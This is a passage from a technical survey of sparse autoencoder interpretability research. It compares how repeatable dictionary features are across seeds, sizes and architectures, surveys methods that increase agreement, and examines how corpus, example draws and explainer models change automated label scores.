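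This is reassuring for a researcher who wants to know what carries most of the information in a layer, but less so for one looking for a rare feature, such as one that fires only when a model is being deceptive. Such a feature could matter a great deal in a few cases and still have a tiny effect when averaged over ordinary text.

Stable and unstable features also had different kinds of labels. Gerasimov and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-32B as both explainer and scorer, and compared only labels that scored above 0.7. Labels for unstable features tended to be about spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Labels for stable features more often described grammatical roles, topics or phrases, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

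| Word in the label | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |

Another language model, GPT-5, could detect the difference. After seeing 50 labels from each group, without being told what the groups were, it sorted 100 new labels with 88% accuracy. With only 100 labels tested, the margin of error is about six percentage points. How often a feature fires may also explain part of the difference in wording, since features that fire rarely are more likely to have narrow triggers, whether or not they are stable.

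Even so, the word "substring" in a label does not reliably identify an unstable feature. The percentages correspond to about 400 of the 1,020 unstable labels and 740 of the 6,547 stable ones, so most labels containing the word belonged to stable features.

### Why the published figures disagree

Paulo and Belrose contrast their results with earlier reports by Leask and colleagues and by Braun, Taylor and colleagues that GPT-2 dictionaries shared over 90% of their features. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues used maximum cosine similarity to compare dictionaries trained from two seeds, and concluded that ordinary ReLU dictionaries learn similar features each time.

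Song and colleagues argue that TopK dictionaries can be highly consistent. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine similarity was 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B.

| Study | Subject model and activations | Dictionary | Training tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | ReLU, 46,080 features | about 410 million | "similar features" |
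| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP output | TopK, 32,768 features | 8 billion | 42% shared, strict rule |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | TopK, 16,384 features | 1 billion | 75% with a decoder match of at least 0.7 |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | TopK, 16,384 features | 500 million | average cosine 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | TopK, 65,536 features | 500 million | average cosine 0.79 |

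**Choice of measure.** The average cosine of 0.82 measures how similar features are, not what share of them match, so it isn't directly comparable with 42%. The 75% is easier to compare, because the average reappearance rate is also the average share of features that have a match in another run, but it comes from a more lenient matching rule that ignores the encoder.

The measures do not explain the whole gap, because Song and colleagues' dictionaries were also more consistent. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries, features whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average similarity of 0.72, and the others averaged 0.33. The average over the whole dictionary must therefore be below 0.72, well short of Song and colleagues' 0.82. Song and colleagues' results also look better when expressed as a share, since about 83% of their matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58.

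Leask and colleagues chose the 0.7 threshold for GPT-2 because features below it tended to improve the reconstruction when added to a smaller dictionary. They used 0.4 for two Gemma 2 dictionaries. A fixed threshold of 0.7 may therefore be stricter for some models than for others.

Longer training makes dictionaries more consistent, but it cannot explain why Paulo and Belrose found less agreement than Song and colleagues or Braun and colleagues. Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens as Song and colleagues and about 20 times as many as Braun and colleagues. Some features also remain unstable after longer training. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

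Paulo and Belrose suggest that the earlier GPT-2 dictionaries were more consistent partly because they were smaller. This explanation does not fit Braun and colleagues' dictionaries very well. Those dictionaries started with 46,080 features, and the one Braun and colleagues examined most closely still had about 26,000 live features after training. At Paulo and Belrose's ratio of 36 features per input dimension, a GPT-2 dictionary would have about 27,600 features.

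The effect of size also varies between models and layers. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the share of stable features in TopK dictionaries of three sizes:

| Subject model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% | 56% | 63% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 57% | 32% |
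| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68% | 63% | 51% |

Larger dictionaries were less stable in some rows and more stable in others. Larger subject models do not always give less repeatable dictionaries either. Gemma 2 2B is much larger than GPT-2 but had a higher share of stable features at the smallest dictionary size. In the Gemma row, the largest dictionary had the lowest percentage of stable features but about three times as many of them as the smallest dictionary.

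**Architecture** best explains the high agreement in the early GPT-2 work. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of dictionary, each with 16,384 features, on the same GPT-2 layer. One type was JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero if it is below a threshold learned for that feature.

| Type | Average active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
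| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU dictionaries were much more stable than TopK dictionaries with a similar number of active features, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The second ReLU dictionary has far fewer unstable features than the first TopK dictionary at almost the same explained variance, so worse reconstruction does not fully explain ReLU's stability.

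The training objective also matters, so choosing ReLU does not guarantee repeatable features. Braun and colleagues trained some ReLU dictionaries to preserve the subject model's output instead of reconstructing its activations, and these learned quite different features from one seed to the next. When training also required the activations in later layers to stay close to the originals, the features became similar across seeds again.

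### The conflict over ReLU and TopK

Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking. On Pythia-160M, their TopK dictionaries scored 0.82 and their standard ReLU dictionaries scored 0.47. On Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 0.79 and 0.57.

Dead features are one likely reason, because they count towards the average but have no meaningful match. Song and colleagues found more rarely used or dead features in their ReLU dictionaries than in their TopK ones. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training term that helps make dead features useful again. Only 0.3% of features were unstable in one of their ReLU settings, so few can have remained dead in random directions.

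Dead features would have to be very common to account for the whole difference, though. If the live ReLU features on Pythia matched as well as the TopK ones, with an average cosine of 0.82, and dead features averaged 0.1, nearly half the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the average down to 0.47. Song and colleagues describe "several dead features", which suggests a smaller share.

Their choice of settings may also have contributed. For each architecture, they tried several levels of sparsity and reported the one with the highest consistency. For TopK on Pythia, this was $k = 20$, the lowest value they tried, which fits the other two papers' finding that a lower $k$ makes TopK more consistent. The best ReLU result on Pythia came from the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have done better. The 0.82 is therefore better evidence of what a well-chosen TopK dictionary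 can achieve than of what a typical one achieves.

The subject model is another possible cause. Paulo and Belrose compared architectures on GPT-2, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. Song and colleagues' results show that rankings can change between models. JumpReLU scored 0.49 on Pythia, close to standard ReLU, but 0.74 on Gemma, where only TopK scored higher. Training both types on all three models, with the same treatment of dead features and the same measure, would separate these explanations. Until someone does that, the advantage of ReLU is well supported only for GPT-2.

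### One seed for a whole collection

All of these experiments changed the seed on purpose. Keeping it fixed can inflate the agreement between dictionaries, because they start from the same weights.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a public collection of JumpReLU dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that the team started each dictionary with random decoder directions, rescaled to length one, and with biases of zero. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose in a personal communication that every dictionary in the collection used the same random seed.

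This matters for a study of how features change as information passes through a model. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matched features between Gemma Scope dictionaries for different layers of Gemma 2 2B by comparing their weights. A language model then judged whether the labels of matched features meant the same thing. Few did in the early layers, but from about the tenth layer onwards many matches had similar labels. The similarity declined as the distance between layers grew, but remained significant for about five layers. The researchers concluded that features persist from layer to layer.

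Another possible explanation is the shared seed. The dictionaries had the same number of features and the same input size, so the same seed would normally give them the same starting directions. Feature 500 for layer 19 would then start in the same direction as feature 500 for layer 20. Activations in neighbouring layers are also similar, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Two dictionaries that start with the same directions and train on similar activations could learn the same features, even where a different seed would have produced different ones. Paulo and Belrose therefore think the positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

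One of Balagansky and colleagues' findings counts against the simplest version of this explanation. When they paired features by number, without any matching, the errors were high, so most features cannot have stayed close to a shared starting direction. A minority could have, and these might be among the best matches. An easy way to check would be to count how many matched pairs have the same number in both dictionaries. A stronger test would be to retrain the dictionary for one layer with a new seed and repeat the matching.

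Some persistence between layers is probably real. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features, which reappear with almost any seed, were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in the next layer. Because stable features reappear this way, a shared starting point is not needed to explain their directions. But estimates of how many layers features persist for in Gemma 2, including the figure of five, will remain uncertain until someone repeats the measurement with independent seeds.

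## Why trained dictionaries differ and how to make them agree

Retraining a dictionary with a new seed can change its features because training may stop at a poor solution, which better training would help avoid. Several dictionaries may also fit the activations equally well, and then even perfect training would leave the choice among them to chance.

Ghosh and colleagues separate these causes in a theorem about two dictionaries, one trained on all the available activations and the other on a random fraction of them. As the amount of data grows, both end up with the same features, apart from their order, if four conditions hold:

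1. Both runs minimise the same loss on the same kind of data.
2. The average loss on the sample approaches the average over all possible data.
3. Training gets close to the lowest possible loss.
4. All the dictionaries with the lowest possible loss have the same features.

Both runs in a seed experiment use the same loss and data, so any disagreement probably arises because the third or fourth condition fails.

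### Local optima and short training

Training runs with different seeds can stop at different local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve. Many of these solutions seem about equally good. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built new dictionaries from the pool. One used the features that reappeared most often across runs, and another used a random selection. After brief further training, both reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. A third, built from the features that reappeared least, did much worse.

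Too little training adds to the disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues compared a Gemma 2 2B dictionary trained on 5 million tokens with their 500-million-token reference. Matching by encoder and by decoder already gave the same counterpart for 67% of features, but the average decoder cosine similarity was only 0.45. At such similarities, a feature and its counterpart can have different meanings. In one moderately similar pair, the feature from the short run was labeled as medical topics and its counterpart as mathematical expressions and code.

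These runs probably agreed more than independent ones would have, because the dictionaries very likely started from the same weights, like those in Gemma Scope. The paper gives feature numbers for three matched pairs, and two of those pairs have the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With independent starting weights and at least 16,384 features, fewer than one in 16,000 matched pairs should share a number.

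Longer training can't be the whole answer either, because the share of unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments stopped falling at about 8%.

### Rare features compete for space

A dictionary may have far fewer features than the text has concepts. Song and colleagues simulated this with 800 true features and dictionaries of 80 features. When all the true features were equally common, dictionaries trained with different seeds had an average similarity of just 0.60.

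They then divided the true features into ten groups of 80 and made the most common group ten times as frequent as the rarest. The number of dictionary features a group received rose faster than its frequency $p$, roughly in proportion to $p^{1.34}$. By that formula, the most common group gets about 36 of the 80 dictionary features and the rarest gets about 2. With only 2 dictionary features for 80 true features, different runs can easily learn different ones. This fits the finding that rare features reappear less often in real dictionaries.

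### Splitting, combining and canonical units

A larger dictionary has room for more features, but it also has more ways to divide up the same information. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split in a larger dictionary into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Features can also combine. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features and use two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. The L1 penalty is lower for the second arrangement, even though the larger dictionary has learned nothing new about the model. If the "blue" and "square" directions are perpendicular and each feature has strength 1, the strengths add up to 2.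 A single "blue square" feature needs a strength of only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, to produce the same activation.

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would find *canonical units*, which Leask and colleagues define as unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break into smaller parts). The seed experiments are evidence against uniqueness, and the features missing from smaller dictionaries, such as the one for "make sure", are evidence against completeness.

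To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, with 2,304 units, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder used about four units to rebuild each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the feature's label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

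The parts are therefore meaningful, but they account for only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions. The breakdown also depends on the size of the second autoencoder, so there is no more reason to treat its units as canonical than those of the first. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right for every task, and they leave open whether canonical units exist.

### Different axes for the same plane

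Some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data and space. Suppose that a concept occupies a plane, and that all its activations lie between north and north-east. One dictionary has features pointing east and north, and another has features pointing north-east and north-west. For an activation that is 1 unit east and 3 units north, they give these strengths:

| Features | Strengths | Sum |
|---|---|---|
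| East and north | 1 and 3 | 4 |
| North-east and north-west | 2.83 and 1.41 | 4.24 |

Both pairs reconstruct the activation exactly with two active features. The TopK loss contains only the reconstruction error, so it is the same for both. An L1 penalty can favor one pair because the sums of their feature activations differ, unless the activations are spread so that the differences cancel out. This may partly explain why ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty were more repeatable than TopK ones on GPT-2.

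These two dictionaries would still narrowly count as sharing their features under the 0.7 rule, because neighbouring directions are 45 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.71. In higher dimensions, the axes can be further apart. For example, a direction that points equally along four perpendicular axes has a cosine of only 0.5 with each. Two dictionaries could therefore describe the same four-dimensional concept perfectly and share no features under this rule.

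Gerasimov and colleagues looked for signs of this in their GPT-2 dictionaries. They measured the *effective rank* of the unstable features' decoder directions, which is roughly the number of dimensions that the directions fill. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix of directions, and $p_k$ is each one's share of their total, then

$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

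Directions spread evenly over $m$ dimensions have an effective rank of $m$. Unstable features had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, depending on how strict the definition of "unstable" was. Equally large sets of stable features had an effective rank of 80% to 81%.

The main directions of the unstable features in one dictionary also described the unstable features in the others well. A simple classifier trained on one dictionary to identify unstable features by their direction worked almost as well on dictionaries from other seeds.

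However, the region has 450 to 500 effective dimensions, more than half of the space's total, so some overlap between runs is expected. The classifier is stronger evidence because it has to distinguish the unstable features from the others in the same space.

Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial 32-dimensional data from 100 known features to test whether shared regions can cause instability. They gave 80 of the features general directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. TopK dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the learned features corresponding to the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

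Rotated axes can't fully explain this result. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of 46 degrees on either side, so four evenly spaced directions would match any other direction in the plane. The learned features must also have pointed partly out of the plane or left parts of it uncovered.

The 20 features were real, because the researchers had put them there. Instability therefore shows only that the dictionary failed to isolate a model's features, not that the model has no definite ones. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the missing features by clustering what the dictionary had failed to reconstruct, but they had to know in advance how many to look for. They also caution that unstable features in real models may have other causes.

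### What the mathematics guarantees

Mathematicians began studying when a dictionary has only one solution long before sparse autoencoders became popular in interpretability. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem by Hillar and Sommer that relies on the *spark condition*. A dictionary meets this condition if two different lists of feature strengths, each with at most $k$ non-zero entries, never produce the same activation. A dictionary with features pointing north, east and north-east fails when $k$ is 2 or more, because north-east alone can produce the same activation as north and east together. The 20 features in a plane fail for the same reason.

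If two dictionaries both meet the spark condition, reconstruct the data exactly and see enough combinations of features, they must be identical apart from the order and scale of their features. Real dictionaries meet these requirements only in part:

- **Sparsity.** TopK guarantees at most $k$ active features.
- **Exact reconstruction.** Gerasimov and colleagues' main TopK dictionaries left about 11% of the variance unexplained.
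- **The spark condition.** It holds if encoding a reconstruction always gives back the same feature strengths. Researchers can check this approximately.
- **Enough combinations.** Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this from real activations.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable set of $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ examples is enough, where $F$ is the number of features. For 16,384 features and $k = 20$, that is about $10^{133}$ examples, while Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Far fewer examples may be enough in practice. In Song and colleagues' smallest artificial test, with 16 features and $k = 3$, the formula gives 940,800 examples, but TopK dictionaries reached a similarity of 0.97 to the true features with 50,000. The theorem therefore can't explain why real dictionaries agree as much as they do.

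In a 2025 preprint, Song and colleagues wrote that TopK training directly optimises for the theorem's conditions. In the 2026 version, they are more cautious and treat high agreement on real activations as evidence of approximate consistency, without a formal guarantee.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a condition that is easier to measure. The condition applies only to combinations of features that occur in the data. It requires the squared length of a reconstruction to stay within a fraction $\delta$ of the squared length of its list of feature strengths. For two features with cosine $c$, the smallest possible $\delta$ is $|c|$, so features that occur together must point in clearly different directions. If the condition holds and the data are varied enough, the differences between two runs shrink towards zero as the reconstruction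 error does. Nelson and colleagues later prepared a computer-checked version of the proof with help from GPT-6 Astra. In doing so, they found that their original assumption about variety was too weak, but the theorem holds with a stronger one.

They also prove that two runs with identical dictionaries can differ in which features are active. If a dictionary contains both pairs of axes from the plane example, an encoder can use either pair without changing the reconstruction.

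### Methods that increase agreement

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restricts each decoder direction to a weighted average of typical activations, plus a small correction. The typical activations are the centres of 32,000 clusters. On the vision model DINOv2, the average similarity between dictionaries trained with different seeds rose from 0.54 with ordinary TopK to 0.93, while the share of variance explained fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%.

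Part of this gain may come from a shared starting point. In the published pseudocode, each feature starts at its own cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres begin with the same decoder directions whatever the seed. Repeating the clustering with a new seed for each run would show how much this contributes. The features within each dictionary also became more alike, with the highest cosine similarity between any two rising from 0.73 to 0.97. Similar features are easier to match across runs.

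The method may not carry over to language models. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on activations from text, they could not get competitive reconstruction.

**Ordering the features.** *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a method that randomly cuts off the end of the feature list during training, so the earlier features have to work without the later ones. This can help training choose between equally good sets of axes, because the first feature has to point in whichever direction is most useful on its own. The fixed order itself adds little, since matching already deals with reordering. The paper reports better consistency on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M and includes a proof for a special case.

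Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related method, which trains one dictionary to reconstruct well with several numbers of active features. On GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell from 9.8% to 2.8%, but explained variance also fell, from 0.892 to 0.876.

**Changing the encoder and the strengths.** Nelson and colleagues' identifiable sparse autoencoder makes three changes to TopK. It allows negative strengths, so that one feature can replace two that point in opposite directions. It adds a penalty on overlap between features that are likely to be active together. The full version also computes the strengths in five steps instead of one. On artificial data with independent random directions, these changes raised average similarity between seeds from 0.61 to 0.999. The results on Pythia-160M, with 40 active features per token, were less impressive:

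| Version | Average cosine between seeds | Active features in common (approximate) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 23 of 40 | 0.166 |
| Negative strengths | 0.87 | 31 of 40 | 0.177 |
| Negative strengths and penalty | 0.86 | 28 of 40 | 0.179 |
| All three changes | 0.80 | 22 of 40 | 0.148 |

Allowing negative strengths helped most, but made reconstruction slightly worse. It could also make features harder to label, because a feature may need separate descriptions for positive and negative strengths. The full version reconstructed best, but its dictionaries agreed slightly less than those of ordinary TopK, and it took about five hours to train instead of four. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution, but the same result could occur if many dictionaries fit real activations almost equally well.

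Directions in which activations vary little have hardly any effect on the ordinary reconstruction error, so training only weakly constrains how a dictionary represents them. Gerasimov and colleagues changed the loss to give these directions more weight, which reduced instability but made reconstruction substantially worse.

An ensemble combines features from several training runs into one dictionary. Gadgil and colleagues proposed this in 2025, and Gerasimov and colleagues' pooling method refines it by removing duplicates and keeping the 16,384 features that reappear most often. After tuning on about 2 million tokens, the pooled dictionary had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and almost the same explained variance. Its average label score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, but its scores fell on two tests that remove features to change a specific behaviour, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from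 0.107 to 0.090.

The main drawback of pooling is having to train several dictionaries to get one. Some of the selected features also became less reproducible during the final tuning, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. A good further test would be to build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and measure how well they agree.

Web text can include material unlike anything the subject model learned from. Gerasimov and colleagues report that Cho and colleagues (2025) improved agreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds by training them on text the subject model wrote. A dictionary trained this way could miss features that matter mainly for unusual inputs.

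### Whether agreement should be a goal

Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity when they compare dictionary designs or publish dictionaries. If features change with every run, someone has to relabel them each time, and the results of experiments that remove or strengthen a feature may depend on the seed. Nelson and colleagues call consistency a "bare minimum" for some uses, arguing that two dictionaries that imply different mechanisms can't both be correct.

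That argument doesn't apply to every disagreement. A map with axes pointing north and east doesn't contradict one with axes pointing north-east and north-west. Two such descriptions of a model conflict only if each team claims that its own axes are the ones the model uses.

A dictionary can also be useful without being repeatable. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens were often about as good as the reference at identifying a given concept with a single feature, even though few of their features closely matched the reference. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Song and colleagues accept that inconsistent features can still be useful for exploration.

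It is also easy to make dictionaries agree, for instance by reusing one seed, so a stabilising method needs to do well on tests that don't measure agreement. Fel and colleagues ran one such test on images that each combine four known objects. They gave the dictionaries as many features as there were kinds of object and measured how accurately the best feature for each kind detected it. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94% for their method and 81% for TopK. This suggests that the restriction can help a dictionary find real structure, at least when the number of concepts is known.

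Selecting for agreement can also remove useful features. Song and colleagues warn that it may favour common patterns over rare ones, such as those for minority groups or languages with little training text. Pooling carries this risk because it keeps only the features that reappear most often.

Where the ambiguity is real, researchers can compare the regions that groups of features cover instead of individual features. Song and colleagues mention this as an alternative to their own measure. By this standard, the two dictionaries in the plane example agree completely.

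## How examples, prompts and explainers change explanation scores

A label's score can change even when the feature and its dictionary stay the same, because the score also depends on which test text, prompts, and language models researchers choose to write and score the label.

### What the scorer sees and returns

Four scores are in common use. In *simulation*, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, the scorer uses a feature's label to predict how strongly the feature fires on each token of a text, from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so it is 1 for a perfect prediction and about 0 when the predictions are unrelated to the real values.

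*Detection* is a simpler task. Paulo and colleagues show the scorer a label and five shuffled passages and ask which of them the feature fires on. The scorer returns a list of ones and zeros. Suppose that over many lists it accepts 8 of every 10 firing passages and wrongly accepts 3 of every 10 non-firing ones. It then classifies 80% of the firing passages and 70% of the others correctly, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

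*Fuzzing* checks whether the label identifies the right words. Every passage has some tokens marked, but in some passages the wrong tokens are marked. For the "tight end" feature, marking "tight end" would be correct, and marking "about" in a sentence on line coaches would be wrong. The scorer classifies each passage as correctly or incorrectly marked, and the score is calculated in the same way as for detection.

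*Purity* comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*. The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept in the label: 0 for not at all, 1 for partly and 2 for clearly. The researchers discard the passages rated 1, sort the rest by the feature's real activation and compute the average precision:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the top $j$ passages that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all passages expressing the concept that are in the top $j$. Suppose three of five passages express the concept. If they rank first, second and fourth by activation, purity is the average of 1, 1 and 3/4, or 0.92. If they rank second, fourth and fifth, it is the average of 1/2, 2/4 and 3/5, or 0.53. Purity also depends on the share of passages that express the concept, because a random order gives a purity of roughly that share.

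The same label can score well on one measure and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues' explainer labelled one feature as URLs with query parameters, and the label scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could distinguish a marked link from a marked ordinary word, but it couldn't identify which part of a link the feature fired on. Across 800 labels, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings agreed best with fuzzing (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

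The results of all these tests also depend on which non-firing passages they include. A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that developed detection and fuzzing, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but a test can reveal this only if some of its passages contain "stop" without either word before it, and randomly chosen passages rarely do.

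In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text may contain neither, and then a label that names only Socrates gets a perfect detection score. Yes-or-no tests also can't check whether a label gets the activation strengths right. Zhang and Wang built 80 artificial features and gave each one a correct label and a label that swapped its strong and medium activations. The correct label scored higher for at most 22 features with yes-or-no scoring, for 67 when the scorer predicted strengths in fixed steps, and for all 80 in their own test, where the scorer ranks three passages by strength.

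### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend heavily on the choice of text. They found the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions asked what songs mean, while those from Wikipedia began with dates and described past events. The top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these corpora would have found a clear meaning for the neuron.

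Six annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Two of them examined each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. Across four corpora, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions in activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so finding a pattern was weak evidence that a neuron was special.

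Part of the reason is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, where sentences close together tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close together and share a theme, which can change with the corpus. The annotators may also have seen patterns that weren't there, since some found far more than others.

Some meanings carried over between corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for words that became steadily more common, or steadily less common, as a neuron's activation rose. They found this pattern in 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single corpus, and in 1.9% of pairs in all four. That share is small, but chance would produce almost no such pairs. They advise testing an interpretation on several datasets.

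### Strong examples or a wide range

Dictionary features should mix fewer concepts than BERT's neurons, but their labels still depend on which examples the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues tested this on more than 500 features, giving the explainer 40 passages per feature and varying how they chose the passages. They scored every label on 100 passages where the feature fired, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 where it didn't.

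Labels written only from the passages where a feature fired most strongly scored lower on average than labels written from the whole range of activations. They produced fewer false positives but missed more weak activations. One such label, "the concept of a buffer", scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Given passages from the whole range, the explainer identified that the feature also fired on "buff" and "Buffy", and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93.

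For another feature, the strongest passages produced the better label. It was about food and leftovers, and it scored 0.89 on both tests. Passages from the whole range produced a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54, hardly better than guessing. A wide range is the better default, but using it for every feature will lose some good labels. The weakness of narrow labels won't show up if a team tests only on the strongest passages.

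Other choices made little difference to typical scores. Using the Pile instead of RedPajama-v2 raised the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.76. Changing the length of the passages or asking the explainer to reason step by step had small effects, and extra examples helped slightly. These comparisons did not measure changes in the scores of individual features, which can be large even when the median is stable.

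Researchers have also changed the explainer's task. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an agent propose competing labels and test them on prompts it writes. They report better results than from labels written in one attempt. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replace free text with a structured language, which gives more consistent labels with about the same accuracy.

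### Changing one choice at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much individual features' scores move. They studied Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. For each one, they used a dictionary trained with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that sets the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number for each token. Google's Gemini Flash wrote the labels and scored them. The researchers aimed for about 250 features per experiment and changed one thing in each:

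- **Corpus:** the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- **Draw:** five random selections of 10 passages from the 100 on which the feature fired most strongly.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, both given the same passages.
- **Paraphrase:** the original label or one of three rewordings.
- **Architecture:** BatchTopK, ReLU, or Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one.

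For the first four, they calculated the ICC, which is 1 for perfectly repeatable scores. They treat values below 0.5 as poor. The table gives Pythia's value and then Apertus's:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
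| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

Drawing different passages from the top 100 changed three of the four scores far more than replacing the language model that writes the label (the explainer). Many researchers would expect the explainer to matter more. For detection on Apertus, the ICC was 0.926 across paraphrases, 0.846 across explainers and 0.071 across draws.

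Fuzzing is the exception, with a low ICC everywhere. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on it alone. But their fuzzing scores averaged only about 0.51 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 that guessing gives, whereas Paulo and colleagues had a median of 0.76. EleutherAI had earlier found that its own scorer failed to recognise wrongly marked passages. The low ICC may therefore mean that the scorer couldn't do this version of the task, which would leave little real difference between features' scores to measure.

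### Comparing the sources of variation

To compare all five choices at once, van der Ben and colleagues used a *variance decomposition*. It treats each score as an overall average plus separate contributions from the feature, the corpus, the draw and so on, and estimates how widely each kind of contribution varies. These are the resulting percentages, again for Pythia and then Apertus:

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
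|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

Each row adds up to about 100, so the percentages leave out the differences between features. Some figures in the paper's main text differ, such as 59% instead of 50% for draws under simulation on Pythia. In both sets of figures, the corpus and the draw affect simulation, detection and purity scores much more than the architecture does.

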